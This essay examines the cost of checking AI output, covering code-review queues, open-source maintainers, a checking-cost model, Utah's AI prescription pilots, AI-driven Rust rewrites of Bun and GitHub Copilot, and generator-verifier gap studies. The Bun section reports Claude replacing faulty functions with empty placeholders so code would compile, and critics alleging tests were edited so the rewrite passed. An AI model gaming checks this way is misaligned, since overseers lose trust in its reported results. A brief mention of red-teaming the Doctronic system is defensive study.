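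O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes the same difficulty at larger companies, where AI has made it easy to start work but not to finish it. The article cites figures from CircleCI, which sells testing and deployment software. Throughput rose by 59 per cent overall but fell by 7 per cent on the median team's main branch, the version of the code that teams normally release. A few very productive teams can raise the overall figure while the typical team finishes less than before.

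Demand can also be weak. Demirer and colleagues examined four software marketplaces and found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Slow review can't explain why these apps are little used, because they have already been released. Their developers may have tested them too little, or users may never have found them, but Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell which.

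Anyone can publish a book on Amazon without an editor's approval, so readers have to tell good books from bad themselves. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books there between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

Outside software, many firms don't yet use AI enough for checking to be their main problem. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A company that hasn't decided what its staff should do with AI won't have much output to check, and in *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026),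 executives said that most companies had bought AI tools for their workers without working out what to do next. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles.

The evidence supports the claim that review slows down firms whose programmers rely on agents, but it doesn't show that review causes the whole gap between commits and releases. The evidence that checking holds back the average firm is much weaker.

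### Closer reading or rubber-stamping?

When more work arrives than people can check, they can let the queue grow, spend more time on review, or approve changes without really reading them. In an essay published two days before the one on Chen and Stratton's results, Woodruff argued that most teams do the last of these, but withdrew the claim after reading the study. After firms adopted agents, comments per change rose by 38.6 per cent and reviewers took longer, while bug reports per developer did not change significantly. If reviewers had been approving changes without really reading them, reviews should have become shorter and the number of comments should have fallen.

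Woodruff cautioned that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a bug report in a task list is very different from a service outage. In one of the study's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company began to require senior approval for AI-written code.

Hiring more reviewers would not quickly solve the problem. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8 per cent of the reviews. A new engineer can write code with an agent on the first day, but needs time to learn the system before they can spot that a reasonable-looking change will break something elsewhere. Most of the firms had also bought AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

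Closer reading and skipped reviews can occur at the same time. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, another company that sells analytics. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5 per cent, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent. If the second figure is a count rather than a share, growth in the total number of pull requests might explain the whole increase. The comparison also has no control group, so other changes at these organisations may have contributed to both increases.

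Public projects often merge agents' code without a second person reading it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 pull requests by agents, merged in May and June 2026 by projects that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). No human reviewer was recorded for 44.3 per cent of them. The median time to merge was 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex and 4.3 hours for Cursor. Eleven minutes is enough to read a short change, but not a long one. However, the developer who gave the agent its task may have read the code before merging it. The figures also include no human-written pull requests for comparison, and many small projects have only one active developer, so their human-written code is merged without a second reader too.

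Fast rejections are also hard to interpret. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that projects took less time to reject pull requests from nearly all the agents it studied than to reject those from people. The maintainers may have seen at once that the code was bad, or stopped reading when they saw that an agent had written it.

A study of the coding tool Cursor had more favourable results. LeadDev reports that a University of Chicago researcher compared 24 organisations that had made Cursor's agent their default with eight similar ones that had not. The adopters merged 39 per cent more pull requests, with no significant rise in short-run reverts, which are changes that a team undoes soon after merging them. Review evidently did not stop these teams from merging more. But with only eight organisations for comparison, the study could easily have missed a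 moderate rise in reverts, and short-run reverts don't include problems found much later, such as a security hole that goes unnoticed for a year.

Developers also report a shift towards checking. Josh King, technology chief of the AI firm &above, told LeadDev that a project there used to have three or four open pull requests at a time and now has more than 20, and that review takes up about half of a developer's job. IT Brew reports that in a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals, 85 per cent thought AI had moved the bottleneck away from writing code. The survey is much weaker evidence than the measured review times, because it collected opinions and GitLab sells tools for the later stages of development.

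### When strangers submit the work

Open-source projects have less control than firms over how many code changes they receive, because anyone can propose one, whereas a firm can tell its engineers to submit less. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*. Scientific American reports that some projects have seen a rise in poor AI-written submissions that take up their core developers' time. A maintainer has to work out whether each change does what its description says, even though the sender may have spent only a minute on a prompt.

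Some maintainers now refuse to review work from people they don't know. Ghostty, a terminal emulator, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. Other projects can turn off pull requests entirely. These restrictions save maintainers time, but they also shut out newcomers' correct fixes.

Reports of security flaws create a similar burden. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, used to pay outsiders for such reports through a bug bounty. It closed the bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them AI-written, each claiming a flaw that somebody had to look for. Ending the payments removed a reason to submit guesses, but also a reward for finding real flaws.

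Good reports can pile up as well. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI had 217 marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Some of the delay may come after checking, because maintainers who have confirmed a flaw must still write a repair and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Some reports may also have been too recent to have been fixed. Faster checking would help a project like curl more than one with a thousand confirmed flaws and nobody to repair them.

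Scientific journals also depend on reviewers who are mostly unpaid. If each paper needs three reviewers for four hours apiece, a full review of fifty AI-drafted papers would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. AI-written mathematics creates the same load unless a computer can check the proofs. An editor could spend ten minutes on each paper and reject the weakest, which would take a little over eight hours in total. But ten minutes is rarely enough to find an error in a long argument, or to recognise a good idea that the author has explained badly.

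## When does the cost of checking cancel the gain?

An AI system saves time on a task only if prompting it, checking the result and dealing with its errors take less time than doing the task by hand. Queues like those Chen and Stratton measured add further delay, but even without a queue, using the system can take longer than doing the task by hand.

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. Writing the prompt takes g minutes and checking the output takes v. The output is right with probability p. When it is wrong, the checker misses the error with probability m, and the missed error later costs L, in minutes of repair work or their equivalent in money. Otherwise the checker notices and redoes the task by hand, which costs H. The expected cost of using AI is then

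g + v + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL].

Suppose a report takes an hour by hand (H = 60), generating a draft takes 2 minutes (g = 2), checking it takes 15 (v = 15), and the draft is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7). If the checker catches every error (m = 0), the expected time is 2 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 35 minutes, which saves 25. If the checker misses a fifth of the errors (m = 0.2) and each missed error wastes ten hours (L = 600), a wrong draft adds an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 600 = 168 minutes. The expected total is then 17 + 0.3 × 168 = 67.4 minutes, which is longer than doing the report by hand. Without any check, it would be 2 + 0.3 × 600 = 182 minutes.

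Only 6 per cent of the reports contain a missed error, but those errors account for 36 of the 67.4 minutes. Halving the share of missed errors would save 16.2 minutes per report, compared with 7.5 for halving the time per check. A slower, more careful check can therefore take less time overall.

The formula leaves out errors in work done by hand, which biases the comparison against AI. Suppose people get a share q of their own reports wrong and nobody notices. Counting those errors, a report done by hand takes an average of 60 + 600q minutes. The average with AI rises only to 67.4 + 144q minutes, because people redo just 24 per cent of the reports by hand. AI therefore takes less time once q is above 1.6 per cent. The formula also leaves out false rejections. If the checker rejects a tenth of the correct reports, redoing them adds 4.2 minutes to the average with AI.

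*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on real work tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, includes a similar calculation with measured values. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a result took 109. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, needed about four and a half minutes. But other professionals, who compared the AI's result with the human one without knowing which was which, rated the AI's as good or better in only about 39 per cent of cases. If a professional reviews every result and redoes the other 61 per cent, the average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is only 1.12 times as fast as having the professional do every task, compared with about 90 times without review or rework, and it reduces the cost by a factor of 1.18.

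Models have improved a great deal since then, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9 per cent of comparisons. If review still took 109 minutes, the same formula would give about 231 minutes per task, 1.75 times as fast as a professional. Even a model whose work always passed would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because someone would still have to review the work. OpenAI's formula overstates the gain by ignoring errors that the reviewer misses. But it also treats every result that loses the comparison as worthless, which understates the gain because a reviewer can often repair a decent draft faster than starting again.

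### Which outputs deserve a check?

Once an output exists, the prompting time is already spent, and the remaining choice is whether to check it. Let e be the probability that this particular output is wrong. Using it unchecked costs eL on average. Checking it costs v + e[(1 − m)H + mL]. Subtracting one from the other shows that the check is worthwhile when

e > v / [(1 − m)(L − H)].

Catching an error avoids the loss L but means redoing the work, which costs H, so the net saving is L − H. With the numbers above, the threshold is 15 / (0.8 × 540), or about 3.5 per cent.

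The cheapest way to produce these reports depends on how often the AI is wrong. If fewer than 3.5 per cent of its outputs are wrong, using them unchecked is cheapest. Between 3.5 and about 26 per cent, using AI and checking its outputs is cheapest. Above that, having people write the reports is cheapest, which is why AI was a bad choice in the example, where the error rate was 30 per cent.

The damage from a missed error varies far more between tasks than the time a check takes. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant John D. Cook suggests judging each task by the cost of errors and the cost of validation. A flawed AI-generated picture usually does little harm, and a glance is enough to reject it. AI-generated code could be harmless or dangerous, depending on who asks for it and what it is for. This is the reasoning behind risk tiers, in which a firm groups tasks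 by the damage an error would do and sets a different rule for each group.

In the table, H, v and m are the same as in the example, and only L changes. The third column shows how many randomly chosen outputs a checker must review without finding an error before a firm can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below the threshold.

| Cost of a missed error | Check if the chance of error exceeds | Checks in a row with no error found | Time those checks take |
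|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 31% | 11 | Under 3 hours |
| 10 hours | 3.5% | 107 | 27 hours |
| 100 hours | 0.32% | 1,185 | 296 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 0.03% | About 12,000 | About 3,000 hours |

### Audits and staged loosening

Nobody knows a new system's error rate in advance, so a cautious firm starts by checking everything. If errors turn out to be rare enough, it can switch to a random audit of perhaps one output in ten, which cuts the average checking time from 15 minutes per output to 1.5. Such an audit catches fewer than a tenth of the errors. Its main use is to show whether the error rate has changed, for instance after a model update.

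Utah is gradually loosening its checks on Nolla Health's AI system, which prescribes acne treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review), physician review has three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the middle-stage reviews are daily and the pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

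The order of the stages fits the model. At first e is unknown, so every prescription is checked. A next-day review can't prevent a wrong prescription, but it can shorten the time a patient uses the wrong cream, which lowers L. Nolla Health also limits L through the system's design. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the system can choose only from pre-approved treatments, offers no oral medicines and does not cover severe acne.

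The number of patients is small for detecting serious errors. If physicians would notice any serious error and find none in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent if they find none in 500. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. This figure is hard to convert into an error rate, because a clinician who disagrees may only prefer a different suitable cream.

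The service starts at $4.99 a month, which gives the company a reason to loosen the checks. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, two and a half minutes of review use up the monthly fee, so the company could hardly afford to have a physician approve every prescription indefinitely.

An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and a random sample of about 10 per cent then gets a safety review. Counting each class separately is sensible, since 250 sound renewals of one kind of drug are weak evidence about another.

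The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported on progress after about three months. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the reported disagreements between the system and its supervising clinicians ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. A drawback of starting carefully is that the savings can't appear until the checks loosen.

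### What a random audit misses

Random audits work badly when errors are rare and severe. Suppose one prescription in 10,000 harms a patient, causing a loss equivalent to a million minutes of work. If a check takes 15 minutes and misses a fifth of errors, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above about one in 53,000, so every prescription is worth checking. But a firm that audits 1,000 of its first 10,000 prescriptions has only about an 8 per cent chance of finding any of these errors, so it will most likely find none and take this as a reason to check less.

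Checking more prescriptions raises the chance of finding one such error only slowly. The firm would need to check more than 37,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. If it knows in advance where severe errors are most likely, such as in prescriptions for patients who take several other medicines, it does better to check all of those and sample the rest.

An audit of ordinary cases also reveals little about people who try to misuse the system. In the Doctronic pilot, a third party deliberately tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the pilot's safeguards greatly reduce the risk of harm to typical users, and noted that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. They are useful here because they apply to every request, however rare.

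### How Bun and GitHub checked their rewrites

Designers can also reduce v, the cost of each check, by keeping changes small and using existing tests. When AI rewrites a program in another programming language, developers can compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic's Claude, running in up to 64 copies at a time, did the rewrite in 11 days. The old version had 535,496 lines, and the change added about a million. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to read the added lines once.

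The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which was in TypeScript, so developers could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, it contained more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were not being skipped. Two copies of Claude also looked for faults in each change, and Sumner compared much of the old and new code side by side.

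The compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, was a much weaker check. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. The compiler accepted these, although they did nothing useful.

The rewrite cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand. This is a personal estimate from someone who works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the saving would be large even if the true figure were half that. The $165,000 doesn't cover the tests, which the team had already written over several years.

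Nineteen known regressions, things that worked before and then broke, still got through. In one, a line of code looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust leaves it out of the version users receive, so only the version developers use for debugging worked correctly. In another, the new code could store only 270,272 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded that limit. Over a million comparisons had not exposed either fault.

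Critics also complained that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, according to heise's *AI Porting*. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, but that doesn't rule out edits. If developers change a test along with the code, the test may no longer show that the old and new programs behave alike.

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub did most of the work with a team in support. The rewrite took about three and a half months, with around $120,000 in AI use and about three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year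 or two.

GitHub's team used automated tests and human review to check its AI-assisted rewrite of the Copilot runtime in Rust, which took 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The new code has more than 800,000 lines, so the average pull request contained at least 6,250 lines. Reading all of it at 500 lines an hour would have taken almost three people working full-time throughout the rewrite. If the reviewers read only part of the code, the tests had to catch more of the errors.

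Regular releases provided a further check. According to Engineer's Codex, the team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way. If something broke after a release, the developers had far fewer changes to search than if they had replaced everything at once. But users would sometimes be the first to notice an error, so this approach only suits software where a temporary fault does little harm.

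Teams without a suitable test suite can compare the new program's outputs with those of the old one. In a guide to code migrations, Anthropic (2026) describes how its employee Mike Krieger used Claude to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Claude wrote a short script that ran both versions through seven realistic scenarios and listed every difference in their outputs. After all seven matched, Claude designed a broader set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, which exposed small faults that the scenarios had missed.

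Anthropic also recommends testing the check itself. Developers run it on the old program, which should pass, and on deliberately broken code, which should fail. The second test can give a rough estimate of m. If developers plant 20 faults and the check misses four, m is about 0.2. The real value may be higher, because people tend to plant faults they can imagine.

When the old program is the standard, the new one can inherit its mistakes, as Bun's did when Claude copied a counting error from the Zig code. According to Engineer's Codex, agents also tend to miss behaviour of the old system that isn't visible in ordinary use. And a new product has no older version to compare with. The two rewrites therefore show that checking can take little effort in the unusual case where correct behaviour is already mostly defined.

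### Will checking stay expensive?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the cost of automating tasks will keep falling faster than the cost of verifying them. In its model, the cost of automating a task is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. If computing power doubles, this cost halves. The cost of verification is

c_H = w × t / S,

where t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, S is the checker's experience and w is the wage that someone with this experience earns. For a compiler error, t is a fraction of a second, but for an investment in a young company it can be years. More computing power doesn't appear in this formula. More experience makes checking faster, but it may not make it cheaper. An expert with twice the experience needs half the time, but at three times the wage each check costs 50 per cent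 more.

The paper defines the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. This gap can understate how many tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, an area the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone". Suppose that 7 of 10 tasks are cheap to automate and 4 are affordable to verify, but only 2 are both. The gap is 3 tasks, but 5 tasks are in the zone.

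Firms may use AI in this zone because other people bear part of the loss. In the earlier example, suppose the firm bears only 100 of the 600 minutes lost to a missed error, and customers bear the rest. The firm spends or loses 60 minutes if it writes the report by hand, 37.4 if it uses AI and checks the output, and 32 if it uses AI without checking. It will skip the check, although the total for everyone is then 182 minutes. Making the firm liable for the full 600 minutes would remove the incentive to skip the check, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends liability rules for this reason.

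The paper also argues that automation will reduce the supply of good checkers. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, so if AI takes over entry-level jobs, fewer people will acquire the experience S. Experts who check AI output also produce records that developers can use to automate more of the experts' work. But practising with AI could compress years of experience into months, according to MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026).

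Checking less often can also reduce costs. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model jobs as sequences of steps, such as finding data, analysing it and drafting a report. A firm can have a person check the AI's output after each step, or let the AI do several steps in a row and check only the final result. The cost of verifying such a chain does not rise with its length, but a longer chain is more likely to fail somewhere.

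Whether it is faster to have an AI attempt several steps at once or one at a time depends on how often it succeeds at each step. As a simplified example, suppose each attempt takes 5 minutes of prompting and checking, whether it covers one step or three, and the person repeats failed attempts until one succeeds. If the AI succeeds at each step with probability 0.9, three separate steps take an average of 3 × 5/0.9 = 16.7 minutes. A chain of three succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and takes an average of 5/0.729 = 6.9 minutes. If the probability is 0.5, the separate steps take 30 minutes and the chain takes 40. The chain is faster when the success rate per step is above about 58 per cent.

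In this model, AI can take over a step that a person does better. Suppose a person needs 4 minutes to find the data. If the AI did only that step, it would take up 5/0.9 = 5.6 minutes of the person's time, so the person should do it. But if the AI already does the analysis and the report in one chain, adding the data search raises the person's time from 6.2 to 6.9 minutes. That increase of 0.7 minutes is much less than the 4 minutes the person would spend finding the data. Better AI may therefore change little until a longer chain saves time, and then the firm reorganises the work.

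The data fit these predictions. Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other, and that occupations use AI less when the suitable steps are scattered. They also compared similar steps in different occupations and found that AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. However, a language model generated the order of steps for each occupation. Less checking is also only one possible explanation, since people may group steps to avoid explaining the background to the AI again.

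The chain model assumes that checking a report takes the same effort whether a person or an AI found the data. This is doubtful if the AI has used last year's figures by mistake, because the report may still look sound. The checker then has to go back to the data, which raises v, or risks missing the error, which raises m. Longer chains would save less than the model predicts wherever early mistakes are not visible in the final result.

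The main objection to expecting a widening gap is that checking costs can fall too. For example, the Bun tests ran without a person reading each result, and Krieger had Claude build the comparison script. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* partly avoids this objection through its definition of verification. Once people have turned a check into something measurable, such as a unit test, the paper counts it as execution, not verification. Verification then covers only the checks nobody has managed to automate, so it predictably stays expensive. It would be useful for a firm to know how much of its total checking work falls into that category, but the definition doesn't show that.

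The prediction is also largely untested. The formulas for the two costs are assumptions of a theoretical model, and a falling price for AI output is evidence about only one of them. A test would need to track, over several years, how long people take to check the same kinds of task and how many errors they miss. GDPval measured review time but not missed errors. Without a count of missed errors, a firm can't tell whether faster reviews have made checking cheaper or just moved the cost from v to L.

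## How is the gap measured in language models?

Researchers mostly measure the gap on problems with an answer key, because they can count a verifier's mistakes only if they know which answers are right. The verifier judges each answer without seeing the key. Song and colleagues expressed the measured gap as a formula, which several later studies build on.

Let f be the generator and g the verifier. J(f) is the average true score of the generator's answers, which is simply its accuracy when every answer is either right or wrong. The verifier gives each answer a score û_g, and a rule w turns the score into a weight. Multiplying each answer's original probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives a filtered generator, f[w(û_g)]. The gap is

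gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

In the simplest case, accepted answers have weight 1 and rejected answers have weight 0. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a school problem in which Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so the right answer is $10. A model answers five times and gets $10 three times, $6 once and $8 once, so its accuracy is 60 per cent. The verifier accepts two of the $10 answers and the $8 answer. Two of the three accepted answers, or 66.7 per cent, are right, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

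The verifier made one false acceptance and one false rejection here, and the false acceptance reduced the gap much more. Correcting only the false rejection would make three of four accepted answers right, for a gap of 15 points, while correcting only the false acceptance would leave two accepted answers, both right, for a gap of 40. Rejecting correct answers, however many, does not reduce the gap as long as the answers the verifier accepts are correct.

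A generator that is already 99 per cent accurate can't have a gap of more than one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap. They divide the gap on each question by the generator's error rate on that question, then average the results. In the babysitting example, the relative gap is 6.7 / 40, or about 17 per cent.

### What happened when models judged their own answers

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Base models have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 128 times and then judged each answer once. In one method, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model reasoned in writing before giving a yes or no, or a mark out of ten. In a third, it compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

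Small models showed little or no gap with nearly all of these methods. When larger models reasoned and gave a mark out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining (the initial training on text). The absolute gap showed no such trend.

The growth in the relative gap doesn't prove that larger models are better judges. Suppose a generator is right with probability p, and a verifier accepts a share t of its right answers and a share s of its wrong ones. The relative gap on that question is then

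p(t − s) / [s + p(t − s)],

which rises with p even if t and s stay the same. With t = 0.9 and s = 0.3, raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the relative gap from 38 to 64 per cent, while the absolute gap falls from 26 points to 6.

Song and colleagues also varied the generator and the verifier one at a time, which separates their effects better. The table shows some of the gaps they measured, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from Cobbe and colleagues' study. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, and the verifiers gave marks out of ten.

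| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Larger verifiers widened the gap and larger generators narrowed it. When the smallest model filtered the largest model's answers, accuracy fell. A strong generator leaves less room for improvement, and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that its errors are also harder to spot. In the paper's mathematics tests, the same 72-billion-parameter verifier rejected 68 per cent of wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

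Zhou and colleagues also found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39 per cent of false rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A model that checks this way loses much of the expected advantage of checking, because it still has to find the answer.

### Why self-training stops helping

A model with a positive gap can repeatedly train on the answers it accepts, which should make it more accurate. When Song and colleagues did this with Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. Accuracy rose, but the models solved fewer problems than before when given many attempts at each. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training made those answers rarer.

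After one round of training, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models rose by more than the measured gap, because part of the improvement came from learning to put answers in the required format rather than from better judgement.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling-off with a pair of equations. They replace accuracy with uncertainty, which is low when the model gives its own answer a high probability. U_s is the average uncertainty of a single answer. To calculate U_v, the model writes several answers to each question, discards those it marks poorly and keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty for its length. The solver-verifier gap is G = U_s − U_v. During training, the two uncertainties fall at the rates

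dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b),

where α, β, k and b are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Since α is larger than β, the solver improves faster than the verifier, and the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k.

Suppose U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.6, with α = 0.5, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0. The gap of 0.4 shrinks by about a third in each pass through the training data, and both uncertainties settle at 0.5. If U_v had started at 0.4, both would have settled at 0.25, so in this model starting with a better verifier produces a better solver.

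The curves closely fitted ten passes of training with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The model's accuracy on competition problems from the training set rose from 30 to 44 per cent. But Sun and colleagues assumed the equations rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn, and an exponential curve fits many processes that level off. A model's uncertainty also falls when it becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so measuring the solver-verifier gap can't replace checking answers against an answer key.

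### Newer models gain less from checking themselves

Song and colleagues' models are now old, and later models behave differently. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. Unlike Song and colleagues' gap, verifier gain pools all the questions, so a verifier can score well partly by rejecting answers to hard ones. Even so, verifier gain predicted fairly well how much accuracy improved when a generator kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer.

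Models trained to reason at length, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, more from judging those of other models in their family, and most from judging those of other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that judging their own answers adds little because these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude test, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. Another likely reason is that models tend to accept reasoning that resembles their own.

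A small gap in a newer model may therefore mean that the model now checks its answer before giving it. It doesn't show that the model has become good at judging answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better answers did not by itself make it better at checking them, but training it only to check did improve its answers.

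### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Song and colleagues also gave their models 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The 7B version of Qwen-2 solved 2 per cent of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts did not improve this. The 72B version solved 9 per cent, which filtering raised to 26 per cent. Song and colleagues suspect that the training data contained plenty of mathematics checking but little sudoku checking.

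Trivia questions should show no gap, because a model that never learned a fact can't use it to check an answer either. On the Natural Questions dataset, the Qwen-2 models answered between 7 and 41 per cent of the questions correctly, and the gap stayed below one point.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) reached a different result in *The Future of Facts*. They distinguish three kinds of gap: computational, as in sudoku; factual, between recalling and recognising a fact; and aesthetic, as when someone recognises great prose but can't write it. To study factual gaps, they trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognise them. When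 the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score about half the time. It accepted the right score in 80 per cent of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88 per cent.

They suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had seen the facts often enough for both abilities to level off. This is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 41 per cent or less, unless the models knew some of the facts well and had rarely seen the rest. A simpler explanation is that the two studies tested different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer and asked whether the model recognised it, whereas Song and colleagues' verifiers saw only answers the model had produced. If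 GPT-5.4 never produces the right score for a game, filtering its answers can't help, even if it would recognise that score. A model is also likely to accept its own wrong answers more readily than a score that someone has altered. Both results can therefore be correct, and a model can help a person choose between two candidate answers even when it gains little from checking its own.

There is less evidence for aesthetic gaps. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that the gap is larger in creative work because a piece has to be both good and new. Testing this with Song and colleagues' definition would require a true score for each story or poem.

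### Producing, judging and writing the standard

Some findings seem to show the opposite, with models better at producing responses than at judging them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten, at least one model was better than people at writing a response but worse at picking the right one from a list. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

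The paradox is that a person who writes as well as GPT-4 would normally understand the text better than GPT-4 does. This doesn't imply a negative measured gap, which would mean that the model's judgements would make its own answers worse. West and colleagues didn't test that, and their two scores aren't directly comparable, because human raters marked the writing while the choices were marked against an answer key.

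Models can also be better at judging whether an item fits a rule than at listing every item that fits. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the right words and includes few wrong ones. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.76 when it judged the words one at a time, but 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fit. It scored 0.999 when it wrote the rule as a short program, so it understood the rule but couldn't reliably list the words that fit it.

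Test suites caused more serious problems, because the models had to work out from a written description what a program should do. Qwen2.5-72B was good at judging whether programs were correct, with an F1 of 0.90, but the test suites it wrote accepted only 42 per cent of correct programs while rejecting 97 per cent of wrong ones. Many of the models' suites checked for the wrong output or required behaviour that the description never mentioned.

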